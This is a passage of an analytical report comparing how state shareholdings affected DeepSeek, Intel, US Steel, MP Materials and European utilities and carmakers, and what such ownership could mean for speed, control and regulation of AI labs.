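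State guidance funds invest less than their announced totals. CSET counted 1,741 of these funds by early 2020, with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan, of which they had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43%.

In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, tried to improve the funds' incentives. Its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* forbid governments from setting up funds to attract companies to their area, and encourage them to lower or drop local-investment requirements. Evaluators should no longer judge a fund on one project or one year's result, and officials who did their work properly should not be punished for a loss. These changes make it easier for a fund to back risky research, and they also weaken the fear of losses that had restrained some managers.

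The rules address complaints that Chinese researchers share. In *风投业如何助力中国人工智能产业实现更好发展*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yuan (2025) criticises a poor division of labour between state and private capital, short-term investing, and investors' habit of rushing into fashionable industries together and then rushing out.

### The national AI fund

The central government set up the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($9 billion), less than OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The fund's partners are Guozhi Investment, a Shanghai management company, and the third phase of the "Big Fund", which finances China's chip industry, according to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*.

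A much larger fund, the national venture capital guidance fund, followed in March 2025. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* put its planned size at $138 billion, but the fund also covers several other technologies, and part of the money is to come from other investors.

Officials registered the AI fund on 17 January 2025, three days before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous abroad. The fund therefore wasn't a response to R1. It didn't buy a stake in DeepSeek until 17 months later.

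### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek became a national champion without state shareholders. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside investors for years. By the spring of 2026 competitors were hiring away his researchers, and ciw.news argues that he raised money mainly to keep the rest. An outside valuation lets a company offer employees share options with a known price. DeepSeek also needed more computing power.

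In May the Big Fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's funding round at a valuation of about $45 billion, according to FT中文网's *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*. Liang instead led the round with around 20 billion yuan of his own money, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The national AI fund put in about $150 million, far less than it had planned, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

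Liang also dictated the terms. Outside investors such as the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than into DeepSeek itself. They have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, which Reuters could not verify (The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*).

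DeepSeek sought 50 billion yuan in its second round, in the autumn, then raised its target to 80 billion and finished with about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Later reports put the total at 105.5 billion, or nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the big technology companies in the round. These institutions supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to figures that the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 took from that report for *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

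| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported size | 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Reported value of DeepSeek afterwards | 351–400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Liang's own money | 20 billion yuan | None, on the reported figures |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| State-backed investors | 2% | 27% |

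### Checking the figures

Public filings support the 2% figure. In July the company registry added two direct shareholders in DeepSeek, the national AI fund with 0.28% and Liang's investor partnership with 8.52%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Two days later a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake. That implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan for the whole company, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) (the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). At that price the state fund's 0.28% cost about 980 million yuan, or 1.9% of the round.

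The reported size of the round, 51 billion yuan, also fits. Subtracting Liang's 20 billion leaves 31 billion, which is about what the two new shareholders' combined 8.8% of DeepSeek was worth at the same price. But the 2% seems to include only the national AI fund. Several state-owned banks also acquired a small indirect interest through the National Green Development Fund, so the state's total contribution was probably a little higher.

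The 27% figure is harder to confirm. China Mobile and a unit of CITIC Securities, both state-controlled, each supplied about 7.7% of the money in the second investor partnership, according to the registry data in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Together they account for about 15% of the round. China Telecom and affiliates of the insurer China Life and the investment bank CICC also took part, which makes 27% plausible. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, relaying a Chinese news site, says only that state money exceeded a fifth. The exact percentage depends on how one classifies companies with both state and private owners, such as the chipmaker SMIC, whose investment arm joined the round.

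The public record does not establish the voting terms. The registry shows that the national AI fund owns its shares directly, which is consistent with its having voting rights, but the evidence that it is free to sell them comes from press reports. Neither DeepSeek nor its investors had confirmed the terms when TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) appeared in June, and DeepSeek had still not disclosed the details of the second round by 20 November.

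### How much the state's vote is worth

Ciw.news concludes from the fund's special position that the state now has direct influence over DeepSeek's research plans, licences and foreign deals. The size of the fund's stake barely supports this. After the first round, Liang and the partnerships he controlled held 99.7% of the shares, so the fund could not have outvoted him. A private contract could still give the fund a veto or a board seat. Ciw.news mentions an outside "seat", but the only detail it gives is the right to vote.

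The second round probably made the fund's stake smaller. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. If the fund bought nothing, its stake fell from 0.28% to 0.23%. The new investor partnership bought almost all the new shares, and an existing shareholder must have bought the rest, which amount to 0.16% of the company. If the fund was that buyer, it now owns about 0.39%. Liang's economic interest fell to roughly 67%, but he also controls the company that manages the new partnership.

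A direct shareholder has one advantage over Tencent and CATL. Chinese company law entitles it to see a company's financial reports and the minutes of its shareholders' meetings. The state may value this information more than a vote it cannot win, though it could also get much of the information as a regulator.

The other state-backed investors seem to have accepted the same terms as private ones. 世界新聞網 reports that some state investors did not invest because they would not join the partnership. Those that did join may simply have wanted a profit. CITIC Securities, for example, is preparing DeepSeek's possible stock-market listing, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. Shares bought before a successful listing usually gain value.

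### Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had closer ties to the state from the start. It grew out of research at Tsinghua, a public university, and state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into it in March 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value had reached $95 billion by June, according to Jiang.

Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, relied more on private technology companies. Alibaba bought about 36% of it for roughly $800 million in the financial year that ended in March 2024. Investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion in June 2026, less than a third of Zhipu's value. But a valuation is a poor measure of how quickly a lab improves its models, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of state money from the effects of talent or strategy.

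### Special management shares

The Communist Party proposed special management shares in 2013 for state-owned media companies that were taking on other investors. Rules on internet news extended the idea to online platforms in 2017. The state takes a very small stake in the Chinese subsidiary that holds the relevant licences, and the subsidiary's articles of association give the state rights that a 1% shareholder would not normally have.

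ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is the best-known case. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. One of the owners was a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2023 that the subsidiary's articles of association gave this director a say in strategy, investment and senior executives' pay, and the right to appoint the person in charge of censoring content.

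In January 2023 a state entity also took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The *Financial Times* described the purpose as closer control over the content of the video service Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The subsidiary gained a new director with the same name as an official at the internet regulator. Later that year a state entity acquired 1% of a Tencent media subsidiary. Weibo, a social network, had made a similar deal in 2020 and disclosed that the state's director could veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

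These holdings give the state almost no financial reason to want faster AI development. The state reportedly paid a nominal price of about 2 million yuan for its 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary. That would value the whole subsidiary at 200 million yuan ($31 million at the time), while investors valued ByteDance at hundreds of billions of dollars. The state acquired no part of the parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

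ByteDance and Alibaba now develop some of China's most widely used AI models, so a director with power over content could in principle influence what their chatbots may answer. The state can also do this without owning shares, because rules in force since August 2023 require every company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public to keep its output within political limits.

### Why private investors avoid state money

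Liang could bargain hard with the state because other investors wanted to join. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) tested whether private investment firms in China generally welcome a government partner. The researchers worked with the country's leading service provider for venture capital and private equity. They surveyed the investors who supply capital and the firms that manage it, which together handled nearly $1 trillion.

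Each participant rated profiles of imaginary investment partners. The researchers randomly varied the partners' characteristics, including government ties, so differences in ratings could not come from government partners also being larger or older. Participants knew the profiles were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real partners.

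The average private management firm preferred investors without government ties, and this preference was strongest among the private firms with the best records. State-owned management firms did not share it. The main reason the researchers found was political interference in investment decisions. Private firms apparently thought the harm from interference outweighed the benefits of good connections.

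The experiment predates the boom in language models, and its participants were fund managers, not AI developers. DeepSeek's terms still fit the result well. They let the company take a lot of state money while leaving nearly all the state investors without a vote. A weaker company would have found such terms much harder to get.

If the best firms avoid government money, state funds will invest in weaker ones, which adds to the selection problem when comparing state-owned and private firms.

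### Which companies the state backed first

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) compares the investments of Chinese government and private venture capital funds. Government funds put about $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They invested across more of the country than private funds did. The firms they chose looked weaker at the time, judging by the software those firms had produced, but then grew faster than the ones private funds chose.

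Private funds also tended to invest in a firm after a government fund did, particularly when the firm had looked weak and the government fund came from the firm's home area. Beraja and colleagues suggest that local officials know things about local firms that distant investors do not, so private funds treat a government investment as a sign that a firm is worth a closer look.

The same pattern has less flattering explanations. A firm that starts with little software can double its output more easily than one that already has a lot. Private funds may follow the state because they expect the firm to receive government contracts, not because they trust officials' judgement.

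These results differ from DeepSeek's history because they concern different companies. Government funds led private investors into thousands of small AI firms, many outside the main technology centres. Among frontier developers, the order of state and private involvement varied. The state invested in DeepSeek only after private money had built it and its models had become famous, whereas Zhipu began with public research. State investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026).

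Governments can also speed up AI firms by buying from them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese facial-recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them access to large amounts of data. The police did not need to own any part of the companies to have this effect.

### Speed and control at DeepSeek

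State equity probably added less to DeepSeek's speed than its 27% share of the second round suggests. State-backed investors reportedly supplied about 28 billion yuan of that round. Without them, the company would still have raised 77 billion, 50% more than its original target. Bortolotti and colleagues similarly found that European firms with small state shareholdings did more research only when they had trouble raising money elsewhere. However, some private investors may have joined because the state did, in which case the state's influence would be larger than its own contribution.

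Computing power might matter more. American export rules restrict the chips that DeepSeek can buy, and China Mobile and China Telecom both run large data centres. If owning part of DeepSeek led them to give it better access to those centres, state ownership would be speeding up its work. No published evidence shows this yet. Mint reported that DeepSeek was already helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to powerful models before the state bought any shares.

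DeepSeek's low prices and ambition also predated the state's investment. It had undercut competitors since its early models, and Liang had long said that he wanted to build artificial general intelligence. He repeated this to investors in May, adding that the company was only interested in making its models more intelligent.

The government also had influence over DeepSeek before it owned any of the company. In March 2025 TechCrunch relayed a report that DeepSeek's owner had collected some researchers' passports to stop them from travelling abroad, and that the provincial government of Zhejiang was screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders. The national AI fund first bought shares in DeepSeek more than a year later.

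## What the US government did for Intel after becoming its shareholder

The US government took its stake in Intel while the chipmaker was struggling, whereas Chinese state funds bought shares in DeepSeek after it had succeeded. Intel lost about $19 billion in 2024, had missed most of the AI boom, and was spending heavily on a foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design. On 22 August 2025, Intel agreed to a deal that made the government its largest shareholder. Officials have had more than a year to favour the company, so Intel is the closest American test of how a state shareholder treats a national champion.

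### The terms of the stake

Under the agreement in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would pay Intel $8.87 billion and receive 433.3 million shares, equal to 9.9% of those already outstanding. The Biden administration had awarded Intel this money as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. About $5.7 billion was for commercial factories, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government. The Commerce Department received most of its shares at closing. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, and Intel releases them as the Secure Enclave payments arrive.

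The stake came without a board seat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025). The department must generally vote for the board's nominees and proposals, but it can vote as it likes on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. On paper, it therefore has less power than a private investor with the same number of shares.

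The government also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of the foundry business falls below 51%. The warrant makes selling the foundry more expensive for Intel's other shareholders as the share price rises. At the closing price on the day of the deal, $24.80, using it would have earned the government about $1.2 billion at their expense. At the price on 1 December 2026, $62.54, it would earn about $10.2 billion.

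That penalty matters because the foundry loses so much money that private shareholders might prefer to sell it. But the government did not need shares to prevent a sale, because the Biden administration's November 2024 grant agreement had already required Intel to keep at least 50.1% of the foundry if it became a separate private company.

The new agreement also released Intel from most of its obligations under the factory grants. Intel had earned payments by reaching milestones, such as finishing a building. A month before the deal, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced that he was slowing construction in Ohio. In exchange for shares, the government gave up much of its power to withhold money if Intel built too little.

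### Which help came first

Officials arranged or encouraged several deals for Intel. Some came before the government owned any shares.

| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Reuters reports that the administration has asked the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to help turn Intel around | Five months before the stake |
| Summer 2025 | Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ask Apple to use Intel's factories | Probably before the stake |
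| 18 August 2025 | The Japanese investor SoftBank announces a $2 billion investment | Four days before |
| September 2025 | Nvidia announces a $5 billion investment and orders custom data-centre chips | Four weeks after |
| April 2026 | SpaceX brings Intel into Terafab, its chip-manufacturing project | Eight months after |
| June 2026 | Trump announces that Apple will use chips made by Intel | Ten months after |

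The most direct help reported is the pressure on Apple. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, went to Washington in the summer of 2025 to argue against a 100% tariff on imported chips, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that summarised a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Apple escaped the tariff by promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. During the talks, Trump and Lutnick also asked Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips.

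Trump announced on 6 August 2025 that companies building in the United States, including Apple, would not pay the tariff. If officials made the request during the talks that led to this announcement, they made it at least two weeks before the government owned any of Intel. Their leverage over Apple came from the tariff, which they could have used on behalf of any company.

Officials' role in bringing about the Nvidia deal is less clear. The *Journal* presented the deal as a result of White House pressure. But when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced it, he said that the administration had played no part and that engineers from the two companies had been working on the idea for nearly a year. If he is right, the work began long before the government took its stake. Huang had reason to play down political pressure, and officials had reason to exaggerate their influence.

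Intel's contact with the Commerce Department is better evidence that ownership changed their relationship. Tan goes to Washington about once a month to meet department officials, and he regularly calls Lutnick to report on customers and progress. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, briefs Bill Frauenhofer, who runs the chip programme, every quarter. The department has also urged Intel to expand a plant in New Mexico that does advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. The department would want progress reports even if it had only given Intel grants, but it had just released Intel from most of its grant conditions. Its interest in customers also goes beyond what it would need to supervise Secure Enclave.

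Trump linked help to ownership. On 25 August 2025 he wrote on his social network that he had paid nothing for Intel, that he would help companies that made such deals, and that he loved to see their share prices rise. He added that this was making the country "RICHER, AND RICHER", a phrase that Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* also quotes. But the post is only a promise of help, and most of the known help either began earlier or has another explanation.

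Officials wanted Intel to recover whether or not the government owned shares in it. Intel is the only American company that tries to manufacture the most advanced processors, and most of its competitors' factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. There is therefore no private American champion in the same business to compare it with.

The administration had not always been generous to Intel before the deal. In March 2025 Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing", and Intel warned investors that it did not know when its grants would arrive. On 7 August Trump demanded that Tan resign because of his investments in China. Four days later he met Tan at the White House and praised him. After the deal the money arrived and the attacks stopped. This was the clearest change in how the government treated Intel, but much of it was the administration ending trouble it had caused.

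### What the share price can show

Economists often measure what a deal is worth to a company with an event study, which compares the change in its share price when the news comes out with the change they would have expected from the market as a whole. Even a rough version is informative for Intel, whose share price rose by about 7% on 14 August 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the government was considering a stake. If investors had been certain that Intel would receive all its grants anyway, the price should have fallen by about 9%, because the new shares would only have diluted their holdings.

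Investors must therefore have doubted that the grants would arrive, or expected the government's support to bring in other business. The share price is consistent with either explanation. The shares had also risen by about 3.5% on 11 August, the day Tan visited the White House, according to Euronews' *Trump reverses course on Intel CEO amid US-China chip showdown* (2025). Some of the gains may reflect relief that Trump had stopped attacking him. When Nvidia announced its investment in September, the shares rose by about 23% in a day, so investors valued an important customer far more than a state shareholder.

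Jacobs reports in *Intel shareholders uneasy after Washington converts CHIPS funding into ownership* that the credit-rating agency Fitch left Intel's rating unchanged at BBB, close to the bottom of investment grade, after the deal. Fitch said the deal gave Intel cash but did nothing about weak demand for its products. If Fitch had expected the government to cover Intel's debts, it would have had reason to raise the rating.

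Intel's shares reached $142.35 on 30 June 2026, making the government's stake worth $61.7 billion, but had fallen 56% by 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel*. The administration still described the deal as a great success for taxpayers, with a stake now worth $27.1 billion. That figure includes every share in escrow, but Intel had released only about 24 million of those in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. The released shares and the 274.6 million from the closing were together worth about $18.7 billion.

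The rise had several causes besides government support. Tan reorganised the company and hired engineers and managers from competitors. Intel reported in April 2026 that quarterly revenue from data centres had grown 22%, and Google's cloud business announced large purchases of Intel's processors. The later fall came as technology shares in general declined. The known deals all date from before the fall. If the administration had begun finding new customers for Intel after June, it would have looked like a shareholder defending its investment.

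Intel's executives said that without the government's money and the investments from Nvidia and SoftBank, they would have had to cut capital spending sharply, so the deal probably helped Intel build faster. But the government could have paid the same grants on the same dates without asking for shares.

### Have competitors lost?

TSMC, which now makes Apple's processors, will probably lose some orders if Apple moves them to Intel. Peter Harrell, a former official at the National Security Council, said a government has many ways to favour the companies it owns over competitors with better products. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, expects companies with a government shareholder to have less reason to compete on quality. The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump’s industrial agenda* quotes both, but neither estimates what any competitor has lost.

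Intel's results suggest that it had taken little work from TSMC or Samsung by the middle of 2026, since its foundry business had an operating loss of $10.4 billion over the previous four quarters. Larger effects could take years, because a chip designer has to adapt its design to a new manufacturer's process before production can begin.

### The lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued Tan, the other directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in March 2026. Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that the directors gave in to extortion and that no law allowed the government to take the shares. He wants the court to cancel them. Important passages of the complaint became public on 17 June, and a WIRED article drew wider attention to them in late November.

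On 18 August 2025, four days before the deal, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told Zinsner by telephone that it would be a mistake to think this was a negotiation, according to Intel's notes of the call. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but warned that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). Paisner alleges that the directors first heard of the demand on 20 August. The minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive to the company, but the board approved the deal on 22 August.

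Intel's lawyers answer that the board did negotiate, and that it won better terms and a faster release of the money. One change in the documents supports them, as the government's first written offer asked for warrants over a further 9.9% of Intel's shares and the final agreement gave it warrants over 4.9%. The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act lets the secretary set whatever terms he considers appropriate. The department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the deal was lawful, and the hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

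Shapiro's remark about customers is the best evidence in the Intel case for an ownership effect. If the notes are accurate, an official offered help with sales as a reason to give the government shares, and a company that refused could expect less help. The notes do not show that the department then brought Intel any particular customer, or that only shares would have secured its help. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a former Commerce Department official told WIRED that the department had come to care about whether companies would "give back to the government in cash". Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to pay the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales in China. Intel might have earned the same goodwill with a similar payment.

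Officials can also have influence over a national champion in which the state holds no shares, as happened with Nvidia. Its board forced Huang to resign in November 2026, Trump publicly called for the company to rehire him, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said senior officials had reassured its directors that his return posed no national-security risk. Trump had also tried to remove Intel's chief executive before the government held any Intel shares.

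### US Steel and MP Materials

The golden share in US Steel has had a more definite effect. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick told its chief executive that the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan. Officials had a contractual right to block the plan only because of the share, and they used it to protect jobs, not to make the company faster or more competitive. Trump's most valuable help for US Steel did not depend on ownership. Two weeks before the government received its golden share, he doubled the tariff on imported steel to 50%, which protected every American steelmaker.

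The Defense Department took its stake in MP Materials and agreed to support the company in the same July 2025 contract. It guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its main product, a compound of the rare-earth metals neodymium and praseodymium. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. Comparing the company's treatment before and after the deal therefore cannot separate the effect of the shares from the effect of the guarantee. But the department wanted an alternative to Chinese suppliers and had already awarded MP Materials $35 million in 2022 without taking any shares.

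### How far the Intel case applies to an AI lab

Intel was in a weak position when the government asked for shares, because it needed grants that the administration could delay. An AI lab that could still raise private money could negotiate harder, as DeepSeek did with China's state funds.

The government could easily use some of these methods with an AI lab. Officials could ask companies that want tariff relief to buy the lab's models, as they asked Apple to use Intel's factories. They could learn about the lab's training plans through regular briefings, even if the government had no board seat and had promised to vote with the directors. The lab would also face the same commercial risk as Intel, which earned 76% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024. Intel warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions.

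The Intel case reveals much less about safety. Officials helped the company find customers and money, but they never had to choose between delaying a dangerous product and protecting the value of the government's shares. If the government owned shares in an AI lab, they might face that choice whenever a new model was ready. The Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares, also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for security risks, so it could end up testing the models of companies it partly owned.

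## Protecting the national firm from regulation

A government can help a company without spending money by shielding it from regulation. While officials are drafting a rule, the government can press for an exception or a voluntary code. After the rule passes, the government can postpone the date when firms must comply, or leave inspectors with too few staff to enforce it. If another country makes the rule, diplomats can ask for an exemption, as Britain and France did for Concorde's engine noise.

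A state shareholder has a financial reason to protect its firm from regulation, because most rules cost the firm money. But jobs and national pride give governments reasons to protect private firms too. Light enforcement is also hard to observe, because regulators don't publish lists of the inspections they chose not to make. The best measurements come from an industry where the regulator sets prices and those prices are public.

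### Telephone charges in Europe

Most EU countries fully opened their telephone markets to competition in 1998. A new company's customers needed to call people on the national operator's network, so the new company paid the operator a charge for each minute of those calls. A high charge protected the operator from competition. The national regulator had the final say over the charge, and in many countries the government that had set up the regulator also owned much of the operator.

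Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared these charges in 15 countries from 1997 to 2003. They scored each regulator's formal independence out of 12, counting features such as fixed terms for its members, funding from industry fees instead of the government's budget, and powers that it does not share with a minister. They also allowed for the share of people living in towns, where networks cost less per customer, and for the general fall in charges over the period. Their preferred simple estimate amounts to

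extra charge = state's share of the operator × (1.757 − 0.199 × independence score)

in euro cents a minute. At roughly the average score of 6.5, a wholly state-owned operator received 0.46 cents a minute more than a private one. The average charge was 1.07 cents, so this was a large advantage. Each extra feature of independence reduced it by 0.2 cents. Edwards and Waverman also used an instrumental variable, in case something they had not measured affected both independence and charges. The table shows what the two methods imply for a wholly state-owned operator.

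| Regulator's independence score | Extra charge, simple estimate | Extra charge, instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.86 cents | 1.07 cents |
| 6.5 | 0.46 cents | 0.38 cents |
| 8.5 | 0.07 cents | −0.31 cents |

The negative figure suggests that the formula is unreliable far from the average. Still, both methods imply that a regulator two points above average would remove most or all of the advantage. Independence made no detectable difference to the charge where the operator was private. If the formula also holds for small stakes, a 5% state holding would raise the charge by only about 2% under an average regulator.

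The pattern had clear exceptions. In 2003 the French state owned 59% of France Télécom, yet France had the third-lowest charge of the 15 countries. Ownership and regulation changed slowly within each country, so the estimate rests mostly on comparing countries, and those that kept stakes in their telephone companies may have differed in other ways. The instrumental variable is also weak, because Edwards and Waverman built it by ranking the same independence scores it was meant to correct. The scores cover only written rules, and Britain scored below average although most experts considered its regulator a model of independence.

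Edwards and Waverman describe a motive that could apply to governments with stakes in AI labs. A government that plans to sell its shares wants a high price, so it has reason to delay tough regulation until after the sale.

### Share prices and debt

If governments press regulators to help the companies they own, investors should pay more for those companies. *Reluctant regulation* (Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi, 2013) looked for this effect in 88 European utilities between 1994 and 2005, using the ratio of each company's market value to the book value of its assets. Two years after a country set up an independent regulator, this ratio was about 20% higher for state-controlled energy and telephone companies than for private ones. After three years, it was 15% higher.

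This is surprising, because an independent regulator should make a state shareholder less useful. The researchers' explanation is that some regulators were independent only on paper. State ownership tended to go with higher firm value in countries where few other parties or institutions could block the government. Investors there may have expected ministers to influence the regulator quietly, which would have benefited private shareholders as well as the state. The evidence is indirect, since share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than ministers' actions.

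Private utilities may have influenced regulators in another way, by taking on debt. Bortolotti, Cambini and colleagues (2011), in *Capital Structure and Regulation*, studied 92 utilities over the same years and found that private firms with independent regulators borrowed the most. Debt made up 20.7% of their financing on average, compared with 17.8% for state-controlled firms with independent regulators. When these private firms' debt rose, their prices tended to rise afterwards. A regulator that fears a company will go bankrupt may let it charge more. State-controlled firms showed no such pattern, perhaps because they did not need debt to win favourable decisions.

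The order of events does not prove that debt caused the higher prices, and the researchers had only national price indices for each industry, not firms' own prices. But the theory fits AI labs well. A regulator would find it harder to delay a model for six months if it believed the delay would bankrupt OpenAI and hurt the lenders behind its data centres. The lab would have this protection even if the state owned none of it.

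### Diesel cars in Germany, France and Italy

Car emissions offer a way to compare national champions with and without state shareholders. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected laboratory tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide contained the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

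The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on its supervisory board. Stephan Weil, then the state's premier, was on the board when the emissions scandal broke. In 2017 the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that his office had sent Volkswagen a draft of his October 2015 speech about the scandal, and that the company had softened it. Weil replied that his staff had only wanted to check facts and legal risks.

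But the Federal Motor Transport Authority, not Lower Saxony, regulated Volkswagen's emissions. The authority answers to Germany's transport ministry, and the federal government had sold its last Volkswagen shares in 1988. The authority missed the software for years, until American researchers and regulators exposed it. It then ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars. In December 2016 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany for failing to penalise the company. It did the same to Britain, Spain and Luxembourg, none of which owned shares in Volkswagen.

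Lower Saxony's prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and the money went to the state. Lower Saxony owned about 12% of the company's share capital, so it bore roughly €120 million of the fine and gained about €880 million overall. A shareholder that collects the fines can therefore have a financial reason to be strict. The following year, prosecutors in Stuttgart fined the private carmaker Daimler €870 million over its diesel emissions.

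The French state owned nearly 20% of Renault in 2015. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, France's environment minister appointed a commission to oversee tests of diesel cars, and several Renault models emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. In August 2016 the *Financial Times* reported that the commission's published report had left out important details, according to three of its members. One was that the Renault Captur's emissions system worked unusually hard when engineers prepared the car for an official test. Renault denied using software to cheat.

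If the members were right, the French government hid evidence about Renault, which it partly owned. But it didn't protect Renault for long. In November 2016 France's consumer-fraud agency, part of the ministry that managed the state's shares, sent its findings on Renault to prosecutors. In 2021 judges placed Renault, Volkswagen and Peugeot under formal investigation for deceiving customers.

The Italian government defended Fiat Chrysler even though it owned no stake in the company. In 2016 German officials reported that one Fiat model seemed to switch off part of its exhaust cleaning after 22 minutes, shortly after the official test of about 20 minutes would have ended. The Italian government rejected the accusation, and in May 2017 the European Commission began proceedings against Italy for failing to act.

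Germany's most open favour to its carmakers also helped private firms more than Volkswagen. In June 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government delayed an EU agreement on carbon dioxide limits for new cars. BMW and Daimler would have found the limits hardest to meet because they sold mostly large cars. The final agreement gave manufacturers an extra year before all their new cars counted towards the limits.

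European governments were lenient towards carmakers with and without state shareholders. National authorities approved cars for sale across the EU, and each had a domestic industry to consider. After the diesel emissions scandal, the EU gave the European Commission power to test cars itself and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each vehicle that broke the rules, so leniency from national authorities protected carmakers less.

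### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US government owned no part of Boeing when the company developed the 737 MAX. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, after American Airlines had decided to buy large numbers of a competing Airbus model. Boeing wanted to finish quickly and to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically and designed it to rely on a single sensor at a time. The software contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

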